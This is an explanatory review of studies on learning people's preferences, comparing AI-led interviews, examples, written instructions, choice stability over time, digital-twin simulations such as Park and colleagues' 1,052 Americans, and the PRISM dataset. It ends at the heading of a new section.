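A user's long answer helps an assistant only if it shows what the user would choose. Researchers can test this by counting how many unseen choices a model predicts correctly. In one such experiment, open-ended questions led to better predictions than examples did. In another, examples led to better predictions than a written description did. The experiments differed in whether anyone asked the user questions, what options the user chose between, and what was used to make the predictions.

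### Five minutes with GPT-4

Li and colleagues tested generative active task elicitation, their name for AI-led questioning, on 388 people. Each person told the system one of three things: what kinds of online articles they like, when (if ever) it is right to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. The email task is about belief more than preference, but it is a good test of whether people can think of odd cases in advance.

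Everyone had up to five minutes. GPT-4 led the conversation in three of the groups. It asked the first group open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they enjoy and why, and the second group yes-or-no questions, such as whether they like reading about health. It gave the third group made-up cases to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health. A fourth group got no questions and wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles. The system picked articles at random for one group, and from 15 clusters of similar articles in turn for the other. Each combination of task and method had between 19 and 31 people.

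People then judged new cases: 16 articles, 28 situations in which someone steals bread, or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 read what each person had said and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no.

Li and colleagues wanted to favor methods that learn quickly, because answering questions takes up a person's time. They made predictions after each minute of conversation, plotted the improvement over predictions made with no information, and measured the area under the curve. Suppose two methods both raise the average score from 0.5 to 0.6 over five minutes. A method that rises steadily to 0.6 in the first minute and stays there has an area of 0.45, while one that rises steadily for all five minutes has an area of 0.25.

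By this measure, open-ended questions beat written paragraphs in the article and email tasks and matched them in the bread task. They also beat both ways of labelling real articles. People found answering GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

The size of the advantage depends on the measure. The methods ranked similarly when scored after five minutes, but some of the differences were no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues take this to mean that most of the benefit of the questions comes early and that talking for longer may not be worthwhile. The gains were also smaller, especially for open questions, when the measure was only whether the model gives higher probabilities to the cases a person accepts than to those they reject.

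The email result is weaker than it sounds, because the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In this task, only the made-up cases led to significantly better predictions than no information, probably because it is easier to recognise an odd address than to think of one.

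People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how completely their paragraphs covered their preferences. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating in the article task fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the test cases. In the bread task, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

Some of the gain may come from asking questions of any kind, open or not. In their 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues reported that yes-or-no questions also beat written paragraphs in all three tasks, though the study was too small to show this reliably for the bread task. These questions were not fully structured, since people could answer as they liked. One person, asked about politics, replied that they tried to avoid it but sometimes liked to read political articles, and a yes-or-no box could not have recorded both parts of that answer.

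When Li and colleagues gave the same conversations to the newer GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, open questions still beat all the other kinds of method on articles but fell behind on emails. They found that careless answers misled GPT-4o more easily. For example, one person said no when asked whether an address should contain a period after the @ sign, then accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4 predicted that the person would accept it, but GPT-4o didn't. The person may have meant only that the period was optional, in which case the answer was fine and GPT-4o misread it.

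The researchers also tried Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the interviewer. It performed about as well as GPT-4 but tended to keep asking about one topic. When a person said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral repeatedly asked about emergency shelters and disaster planning. When they asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience in a post-apocalyptic scenario. An assistant that hears "more time with my family" could likewise spend five minutes asking about family and never learn about the mortgage.

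### How much one answer can tell

An interviewer with five minutes should ask the questions it expects to learn most from. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is how much an answer would reduce uncertainty on average, measured in bits. One bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities.

Suppose the assistant with the calendar doesn't know whether its user would take a pay cut, work weekends or move to another city. There are eight possible profiles, and if all are equally likely, the assistant is missing three bits of information. Asking "Would you take a pay cut?" leaves four profiles whichever way the user answers, so it gives one bit, the most a yes-or-no question can give on average. A question gives less when one answer is more likely than the other. Asking whether the user would accept all three changes has an expected gain of only 0.54 bits, because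 the answer is no for seven of the eight profiles.

An open question can give more information. If the system asks what they would change about work, the user might say they'd happily earn less if they never had to work another weekend. That leaves two of the eight profiles, which differ only on moving city, so the answer gives two bits. But the user might instead say they'd like less stress, which rules out no profiles and gives no information. The expected gain of an open question is an average over everything people might say, and it also depends on whether the system understands them.

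Unreliable answers also lower the gain. Under the choice formula with b = 1, someone who values one option 1 unit more than another picks it only 73% of the time. If half the profiles lean this far one way and half lean the other, a question that would give 1 bit with reliable answers gives about 0.16. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) illustrate a similar point in *BED-LLM* with a guessing game where a system must identify a famous man. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly useless because the answer would be about as hard to predict even if the system knew who he was. In their made-up figures, that question gives 0.01 bits, while asking whether he is European gives 0.80.

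### Ten features and a running tally

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used expected information gain to choose questions for real people. Their system, OPEN, combines GPT-4 with a statistical model, and they tested it on news articles. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The statistical model then represents a range of possible readers who weight these features differently, with the most variation on the features GPT-4 ranked highest.

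Each question offers two options, each with two of the ten features. The model calculates how the imagined readers would answer every possible question and picks the question with the highest expected gain. GPT-4 puts that question into plain English and writes an example article for each option. If the person picks science and travel over politics and sport, the model gives more weight to imagined readers who would probably have done the same and less to the others, which is a form of Bayesian updating. It then draws a new collection of readers based on these weights and chooses the next question.

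Participants answered questions for five minutes, then picked the New York Times article they preferred in each of 15 pairs. Like Li and colleagues, Handa and colleagues gave higher scores for fast improvement, but they counted correct predictions instead of adding up probabilities. They varied who wrote the questions and, separately, what made the predictions, with about 40 people in each version.

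| Questions | GPT-4 predicts | Bayesian model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, written by GPT-4 | Far better than with either set of comparisons | Not possible |
| Pairwise comparisons, written by GPT-4 | Worse than with open-ended questions | Worse than with OPEN's comparisons |
| Pairwise comparisons, chosen by OPEN | Worse than with open-ended questions | Best result overall |

When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions led to much better predictions than choices between pairs of features. A likely reason is that an answer in words states the preference directly, so a language model can easily use it. Choices between pairs of features have to be combined over many questions. The Bayesian model predicted better than GPT-4 from the same choices, which suggests that GPT-4 was bad at combining them.

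Comparisons led to better predictions than open-ended questions when the Bayesian model, rather than GPT-4, made predictions from them. The Bayesian model also did better with the comparisons OPEN had chosen than with GPT-4's, which suggests that choosing questions by expected gain helped. But it accepts only choices between options described by its ten features, so it can't use open-ended answers. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 failed to use much of the information in the comparisons, but not that comparisons contain more information than open-ended answers, because GPT-4 may have missed some of the information in those too.

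The test probably also favoured comparisons a little, because the held-out choices were comparisons too. Li and colleagues instead asked people whether they would read each article.

Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted people's choices poorly compared with the weights OPEN had learned. This seems inconsistent with Morris and colleagues' finding that people can report quite accurately how much each attribute of a home mattered to them. Part of the difference is probably that a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. Someone who cares enormously about science and slightly about travel gives the same ranking as someone who cares only slightly more about science than travel. OPEN's results also got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking.

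Predictions were significantly worse when the comparisons weren't put into plain English, and people saw only coded options with a list of the features and had to work out what each option meant. GPT-4's open questions were repetitive, and one participant complained that the chatbot seemed to have its own "agenda". Handa and colleagues tested only news articles, with a list of ten features that stayed fixed during the conversation, so OPEN couldn't find out if a reader cared about something that wasn't on the list.

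### Thirteen lotteries or a paragraph

Ellis and Huang compared choices with written descriptions as ways to predict what a person will choose, without follow-up questions. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could see their earlier choices while writing and had to stay on the page for at least a minute. Finally, they made 13 similar new choices. They didn't know that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions, so they had no reason to make them match their instructions. Their bonus could come from a lottery that they or one of the agents had chosen, which gave them a reason to write useful instructions.

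Ellis and Huang analyzed data from 267 people, after removing six whose instructions contained nothing useful and 23 who had pasted text into theirs. Claude Opus 4.5 made the predictions.

| What Claude knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The instructions they wrote | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from their 13 choices | 73% |
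| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at less than half a choice per person over 13 questions. It looks bigger next to the 65% that Claude scored with no information, because the written instructions added 6 points to that and the choices added 9.

Two choices were enough to match the instructions when the questions were hard, meaning that the lotteries paid similar amounts on average, but not when the questions were easy and one lottery was clearly better. This is consistent with expected information gain, since a question that almost everyone answers the same way reveals little about anyone.

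The instructions Claude wrote from the 13 choices show that a paragraph can hold nearly everything useful in them. Predictions based on these instructions were 73% accurate, statistically indistinguishable from the 74% for predictions based on the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for people's own, and used words such as "expected" and "value" much more often, while people were more likely to write "highest" and "chance". However, Claude was translating choices into words, so this doesn't show that people could have written equally good instructions by trying harder. The results also depend on which model does the translating. Instructions written by GPT-5.4 led to only 71% accuracy, no better than people's own, but GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it was given Claude's.

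Written instructions worked worst for people whose choices broke the standard rules of rational choice. For example, many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. This violates expected utility theory, economists' standard theory of choice under risk, because the second pair of options only divides both chances by four. Among participants with no such inconsistencies, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each inconsistency, up to a maximum of four, went with a drop of 4.1 points in the accuracy of predictions from instructions and 2.6 points in those from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts, which show up in choices without the person having to describe each one.

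The better method also varied from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Before making their new choices, participants had to say which agent should decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which isn't significantly different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so the problem was with their expectations. An assistant that asked its user whether to go by their instructions or their past choices would often get the wrong answer.

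### What an interviewer adds

Unaided writing did badly in both Li and colleagues' study and Ellis and Huang's, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Nobody asked Ellis and Huang's participants whether they would accept a lower average payout in exchange for certainty. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 asked the open questions, including about things that people might not have thought to write down.

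Follow-up questions may matter less than asking about the right topics. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, randomly assigned American homeowners to two kinds of spoken interview about replacing windows and doors. GPT-5.1 interviewed 139 of them and followed up on what they said, while another 154 answered fixed open-ended questions. People spoke for an average of 8.1 minutes with the AI interviewer and 4.3 minutes without it. The AI interviews revealed 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 from the fixed questions.

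A model from Google's Gemini family then predicted how each person would rate two mailers and two commercials on five-point scales. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.03 points, whether it had read an interview with follow-ups or one without. When it had only basic facts such as income and education, the average error was between 1.07 and 1.10 points. Even that small improvement can't be attributed to the interviews alone, because the model read them along with questionnaires about traits such as price consciousness.

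Deng and colleagues used fixed but specific questions. For example, they asked people to go through their purchase from start to finish, including what triggered it, who was involved and what mattered most. Li and colleagues gave their writers only a general instruction to explain their preferences in detail. A well-made list of questions may therefore draw out much of what an interviewer would.

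The interviews also covered buying windows, while the test was about advertising. Deng and colleagues found that predictions were better when the reasons a person gave for a rating had already come up in their interview. Giving the model the person's response to one similar advertisement also improved its predicted ratings. Ellis and Huang's result with two well-chosen lotteries likewise suggests that a couple of directly relevant choices can be very useful.

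### What the person is choosing between

Lotteries are well suited to learning from choices because they differ only in their prizes and the chances of winning them. A standard economic model that mostly sums up a person's attitude to risk in one number predicted 75% of Ellis and Huang's held-out choices, and a handful of choices can give a reasonable estimate of that number. An attitude to risk is also hard to put into words. Someone who writes "I like to play it safe" hasn't said how much money they would give up for safety.

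Articles differ in topic, source, style, length and many other ways, and a person can label only a limited number in five minutes. Someone who says they like science but not finance has sorted thousands of articles in one sentence. Within a single request, an assistant should probably expect examples to work better for some questions and open-ended answers for others. If it needs to know how the user weighs a four-day week against a pay cut, it can learn most of what it needs from their choices between a few well-chosen job offers. If it needs to know what would make the user's life calmer, it would do better to ask, because it doesn't yet know what the offers should include.

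The methods were harder to tell apart on the moral reasoning task, where open questions did no better than asking people to write a paragraph. This may be because the instruction to explain when stealing bread is acceptable already tells people what to write about. Li and colleagues describe the task as very simplistic, so the result is weak evidence on whether open questions help elicit moral views in general.

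### Who reads the answers

GPT-4's trouble learning from people's choices in Handa and colleagues' experiment may have been partly a limitation of the model. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of held-out lottery choices from people's past ones, statistically indistinguishable from the economic model's 75%. Lotteries are easier to analyse than news articles, so this isn't a direct comparison. Still, some of the advantage that open questions had in 2024 may have come from using a predictor that was much better at learning from words than from choices.

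Language models can lose track of answers given in words as well. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o regularly made guesses that contradicted earlier answers and became confident too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation went on. Their method has the model generate a varied list of possibilities, checks each one against all the earlier answers, and discards any that conflict. It then treats the remaining possibilities as equally likely and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In games of 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask good questions. It also improved film recommendations.

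Other researchers have tried to train models to do this kind of work. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant that recommends one of three flights in each round and tracks the probability of each set of preferences the user might have. *TO-GATE* (2025) builds on Li and colleagues' approach with training that penalises ineffective questions. It reports better results than earlier methods on conversations generated by GPT-4, but notes that real people may respond differently.

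When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing invented characters, the methods ranked in roughly the same order as with real people on articles and emails, but not on moral reasoning. Simulated conversations might therefore be good enough for improving questions about news or flights, but they look less trustworthy for questions about how someone wants to live.

### Choices with corrections in words

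An assistant can also guess a preference from a choice, put the guess into words, and let the person correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Beforehand, a language model had identified ten features that might explain choices in each area, such as privacy and respect for tradition in the dilemmas, or humour and emotional depth in films. Everyone made 20 choices. After each one, some participants saw three guesses about the preferences behind it. One group could keep or remove each guess, and another could change it to any of five levels, running from "skip" to "love" in the film version.

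Even without corrections, a model that used only the ten features predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better on dilemmas, and 6.8 points better on films, than one that used ten arbitrary features. This helps with a basic problem in learning from choices. Two options usually differ in many ways at once, and the choice doesn't show which difference mattered.

| Type of correction | Extra accuracy on dilemmas | Extra accuracy on films |
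|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each guess | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Change the level of each guess | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and their advantage faded as choices accumulated, so they would be most useful to an assistant with a new user. People preferred the profile with their corrections in every version of the experiment, even the keep-or-remove version for films, where the corrections hadn't improved the predictions. Like the people who chose the wrong agent in Ellis and Huang's experiment, they were poor judges of which method predicted them better. A user who agrees with an assistant's description of them may be just as mistaken.

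An assistant that has both a person's instructions and their choices also needs a way to handle conflicts between them. Ellis and Huang found that predictions from the two sources disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. In those cases, when the models were given both sources, Claude's prediction matched the one from instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4's did so 49% of the time. If a user whose calendar is full of evening meetings says they want fewer, whether the assistant accepts the next invitation could therefore depend on which model it uses.

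All these experiments collected people's answers and their held-out choices in one sitting, or nearly so, whereas the assistant has to predict what its user will want next month. The accuracy figures are also hard to judge without knowing how consistent people are. If someone had a 74% chance of choosing one particular lottery in every pair, they would give the same answer twice only 62% of the time, and no method could predict more than 74% of their choices.

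## How stable people's answers are when asked again

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, which limits how well any method can predict them. A method can still be right more often than people repeat their own answers. For example, someone with a 74% chance of choosing one of two lotteries gives the same answer twice only 62% of the time, but a method that always predicts that lottery is right 74% of the time.

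That is possible because the person usually leans the same way on a question, even though their answers vary. Someone else might be certain about 24% of questions and pick randomly between two options on the rest. Their answers would also match 62% of the time, but no method could predict them correctly more than 62% of the time. Test-retest agreement is therefore a benchmark rather than a strict limit on accuracy. It is hard to beat, because a method must predict a person's usual answer to nearly every question. The figure can also be too high, since some people remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

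### Choosing the same patient twice

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people change their answers about who should get a kidney. In each comparison, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. The study had five sessions of 60 comparisons each, spread over up to two weeks. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results describe only them.

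Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, so someone who completed all five sessions judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise repeats. In the two easiest cases, one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features, while in the two hardest each patient was ahead on four.

Response stability is the share of times a person picked their usual patient in a repeated case:

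response stability = times the person chose their usual patient ÷ times they saw the case

Someone who picks patient A on eight of ten occasions scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, which is what flipping a coin would produce.

On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so least often on the two easiest cases. If everyone departed at the same rate, two answers from the same person to the same case would match 89% of the time at a rate of 6%, and 68% of the time at a rate of 20%.

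People also changed their answers more often on cases that, judging by their other choices, were close calls for them. Those who considered many features changed their answers more often than those who relied on a few. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The close-call result alone doesn't show this, because the choice formula, which assumes random noise, also predicts more switching when two options are nearly equal in value.

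### Whether the person's rule changed

To tell slips from changes in how people weighed the features, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated how far the predictions agreed beyond chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

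If the two models agree on 80% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always agree.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Two sessions can also produce different models even if the person's rule hasn't changed, because estimating eight weights from 60 choices leaves plenty of room for error.

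People with unstable responses tended to have unstable models too. When the researchers split participants at the median on each measure, 147 were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. They then trained a separate model for each person on 80% of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. A single language model trained on everyone's choices had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more mistakes than the personal models for every group.

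Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. But in three of four tests, predictions for the people who were unstable on both measures also tended to get worse as more questions passed since training. If these people had been following fixed rules with random slips, the error rate would have stayed the same, so some of their rules were probably changing.

### Which answer the assistant should follow

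When a person's choices change, an AI system could follow the earlier ones, the later ones, an average, or none of them. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right option depends on why the choices changed. In their study, the people with stable responses relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them as the sessions went on. Their earlier choices are the better guide if they were getting tired and taking a shortcut, but their later choices are better if they were still working out what they thought, since people often construct preferences as they choose.

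People may change their answers because they have reconsidered or because they are tired, and the record of choices can look the same either way. Technical remedies therefore have to assume one explanation or the other. Giving recent choices more weight makes sense if the person has reconsidered, while treating the changes as errors makes sense if the person was tired. Keswani and colleagues see this ambiguity as a basic limit of learning from choices, and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

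The calendar assistant would face this problem if its user turned down every evening call in March and accepted most of them in April. It could show the user both months and ask whether April is the new rule or was just a bad month. The user can answer without explaining why they accepted the April calls, which matters because Nisbett and Wilson showed that people often misreport what influenced them.

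The kidney study can't show how stable people's job choices are. Its participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices over a few days, whereas people usually choose a job once every several years, with real consequences.

### Simulating 1,052 Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, judged their predictions of people's answers against how consistently those people answered when asked again. The figures below come from the extensively revised 2026 version of the paper unless stated otherwise.

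In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The AI followed a script that sociologists had written for a different project, first asking for the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

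The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. When it worked from survey answers, they removed the questions whose answers it was predicting.

| What the model knew about the person | Survey questions answered as the person did | Share of the retest figure | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
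| Demographics, such as age, gender and race | 60.4% | 76% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 0.21 |

Interviews and survey answers did equally well, and combining them did better than either alone. The combination seems to help because interviews led to better predictions about people's background, work, religion, social class and well-being, while survey answers led to better predictions about their attitudes.

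Dividing by the retest figure makes the results look better than they are, because a model that knows only a few demographic facts scores 76% this way. A more informative measure is how much of the 19.1-point gap between the demographics-only model and the retest each method closed. The interview closed 9 points, or 47%, and the interview and survey answers together closed 12.4, or 65%.

The retest figure also depends on who came back and how soon. Only 72% of the people the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round completed the second, and those who return may be more careful than those who don't. On 108 of 131 questions, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the published reliability estimates, which come from interviews two years apart. More of what a user told an assistant two years ago is therefore likely to be out of date than the two-week figure suggests.

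### Where the 85% figure comes from

The best-known result of this research is that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Stanford HAI's summary, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, is one of many places that repeat it. The figure comes from the 2024 version, which used an older model, GPT-4o. The simulations matched 68.85% of people's survey answers, while people matched 81.25% of their own when asked again. The 85% is the ratio of these two numbers, not the share of answers the simulations got right. In the same version, simulations based on demographics alone reached 71% of the retest figure.

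Interviews outperformed surveys in 2024, but the two were level by 2026, a larger change than in the headline figure. In 2024, a simulation built from interviews reached 85% of the retest figure, against 76% for one built from people's answers to the surveys and games, and the researchers concluded that interviews were more effective for this purpose.

One likely reason for the improvement is that the survey simulations could use more of each person's answers in 2026. In 2024 the researchers removed every question in the same category as the one being predicted, but in 2026 they removed only the question itself. A model predicting someone's view on one question about gender roles could then use their answers to the others. The model had also changed, so it is unclear from the two versions how much of the improvement came from each change.

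Deng and colleagues, who interviewed homeowners about windows, raise the opposite concern, that some of the gain from the interviews may come from answers people had in effect already given. The interview script covered politics, values and family background, which the survey also asks about. For the 2026 version, Park and colleagues checked every pairing of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview. By their count, the interviews still state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

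That is less of a flaw for an assistant. If a user mentions in passing that they never work on Sundays, the assistant should use it. But it means the results reflect how well a model finds and combines what people have said more than how well it predicts their views on subjects that never came up.

Park and two of the other researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before founding the company, and revised the paper afterwards.

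### When people choose with money at stake

Knowing more about people didn't help predict their choices in the economic games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. Other games test whether people trust a stranger or contribute to a common pot. The table shows an average error of 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.29 for those based on interview and survey answers together, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting the average choice for every player gave an error of 0.28, so the simulations were no better than a guess that ignored the individual.

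When asked again, people came much closer to their own earlier choices than the simulated players did, with an average error of 0.21. This means there was a stable pattern to predict. Park and colleagues found that the simulated players chose in a more calculating way than people do, and that richer information did not correct this. They suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

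Participants' written instructions did help in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, but they were for the same kind of choice the participants were about to make. A two-hour account of someone's life provides much more material, but it is much less relevant. Park and colleagues suggest adding a record of what people actually do.

### Twins built from hundreds of answers

A digital twin is a language model that answers as one particular person would, using what that person has already said. The simulations of the 1,052 Americans are digital twins, and other researchers have built digital twins from survey answers alone.

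The best-known set of LLM digital twins comes from Twin-2K-500, which has more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that these twins predicted held-out answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. By that ratio, they look as good as Park and colleagues' interview simulations.

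Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's on the scale used. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

| What the model knew | Average closeness | Average correlation with people's answers |
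|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 survey answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Digital twins built from a person's 500 answers were not reliably closer to that person's real answers than twins built from 14 demographic facts. Both missed by about 1.5 points on average on a seven-point scale. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, which is still low.

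Correlation here measures whether a twin's answers are high when its own person's are high compared with other people's. This is harder than ordering one person's answers, which a model can do well just by predicting that nearly everyone prefers holidays to tax returns. That prediction doesn't show which of two people likes holidays more. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' 2024 correlations compared answers within each person.

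Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with a thought experiment. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would leave the average and spread unchanged but remove all information about individuals. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 twins and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. That might be enough for a company testing a slogan, but average preferences are of little use to a personal assistant's single user.

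### Where the twin studies agree

In the 2026 studies, simulations based on demographic facts alone made people look too much alike. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a study of retirement attitudes in France, Germany and Spain, models given only seven facts about a person produced answers that clustered around the average. They also answered too many financial knowledge questions correctly and said "don't know" too rarely. These problems were smaller in models given about 175 of the person's survey answers. Park and colleagues found that their demographic simulations matched a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the simulations matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

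The studies disagree about how much the extra information helps, and much of the difference seems to come from how closely the new questions resemble the old ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. Its best average correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' new studies. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different models and a household survey includes facts that follow from one another.

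In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set the harder task of predicting Dutch people's later survey answers from answers they gave before 2023 to a different part of the survey. GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers with no information about the person, 51% with background facts, and 53% with a summary of earlier answers plus the most relevant of those answers word for word. Predictions were worst where people's answers varied most and for people with unusual answers, who may well include someone who wants to give up a well-paid career for a calmer life.

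Additional material also had diminishing returns. Kinzinger and Hartmann got most of the benefit from the most informative three quarters of the survey answers. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, still well above the 60.4% for demographics. This suggests that an assistant wouldn't need two hours, although the remaining 20% isn't equivalent to a 24-minute interview, because it came from a conversation that covered a whole life.

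Condensing what people said reduces accuracy, though perhaps not by much. Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins were more accurate with a person's full list of answers than with a written summary of them. Park and colleagues' simulations scored only 0.7 points lower when bullet-point summaries replaced the interviews. An assistant that keeps notes on its user would benefit from keeping the original answers too.

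Deng and colleagues used a model to predict how people would rate advertisements. Even when the model had a person's interview, their response to a similar advertisement, and what they had written about the advertisement being rated, its predictions were off by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The average error was 1.03 points when the model had only the interview and background questionnaires. People rated each advertisement once, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining error came from the model and how much from people's ratings varying from day to day.

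### Predicting a survey with a survey

The studies of digital twins all tested their predictions mostly on questions with fixed answer options, which probably favours twins built from surveys. Park and colleagues suggest that survey answers predicted attitudes well because they were "like predicting like".

A survey answer also shows how someone uses a scale. Some people tick "strongly agree" freely and others almost never do, and some tend to agree with whatever the question says, as Schuman and Presser found. An interview reveals little of this. The personality test provides some evidence that these habits matter. Simulations built from interviews and from surveys reproduced the pattern of people's traits about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. But on a scale from 1 to 5, the interview simulations missed the actual scores by 0.57 on average and the survey simulations by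 0.49. The interviews seem to have shown who was more outgoing than whom about as well as the surveys did, but were worse at showing which number each person would choose, which an assistant rarely needs to know.

Park and colleagues' participants repeated the surveys and games two weeks later, but not the interview, so the 79.5% figure measures only the stability of fixed answers. The study doesn't show whether someone who talked about their children in the first interview would do so again in a second. An assistant could test this with its own user by asking what a calm week looks like, then asking again a month later without showing the first answer. If the user mentions dinner at home both times but a four-day week only once, the assistant has reason to protect the dinners now and to ask more about the four-day week before it contacts any employers.

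## What people say they value in AI responses and what they reward

Developers train AI systems on written principles and on people's ratings of particular responses, and the two can conflict. For example, the person with the calendar assistant might ask for short, honest advice about job offers, then give a thumbs-up to the longest and most encouraging answer.

PRISM, a public dataset, allows a direct comparison because it records both what people say they value and what they reward, using the same participants. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The group included British and American samples that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but overall it leaned towards white, Western and educated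 people.

Participants began with a survey. For one question, they imagined instructing an AI model and described, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave and what they didn't want to see. They then used sliders to rate how important certain attributes were to them, such as whether a model's responses were factual and informative, safe, or creative. Each slider recorded a number from 0 to 100 that participants couldn't see.

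Participants then had six conversations, two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models, instructed to keep to 50 words, answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the top-rated model. Afterwards, participants judged how well that model's first answer did on seven of the attributes from the survey and how much each attribute mattered to their choice.

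The survey sliders didn't separate people very well, since most people rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness highly, with averages between 86 and 89. The exception was whether a model reflects the person's own values, which averaged 54 with widely spread answers. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the sliders and what people said had mattered in their conversations. They suggested that the conversations, the models or the task design might be responsible.

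### What half of the participants asked for

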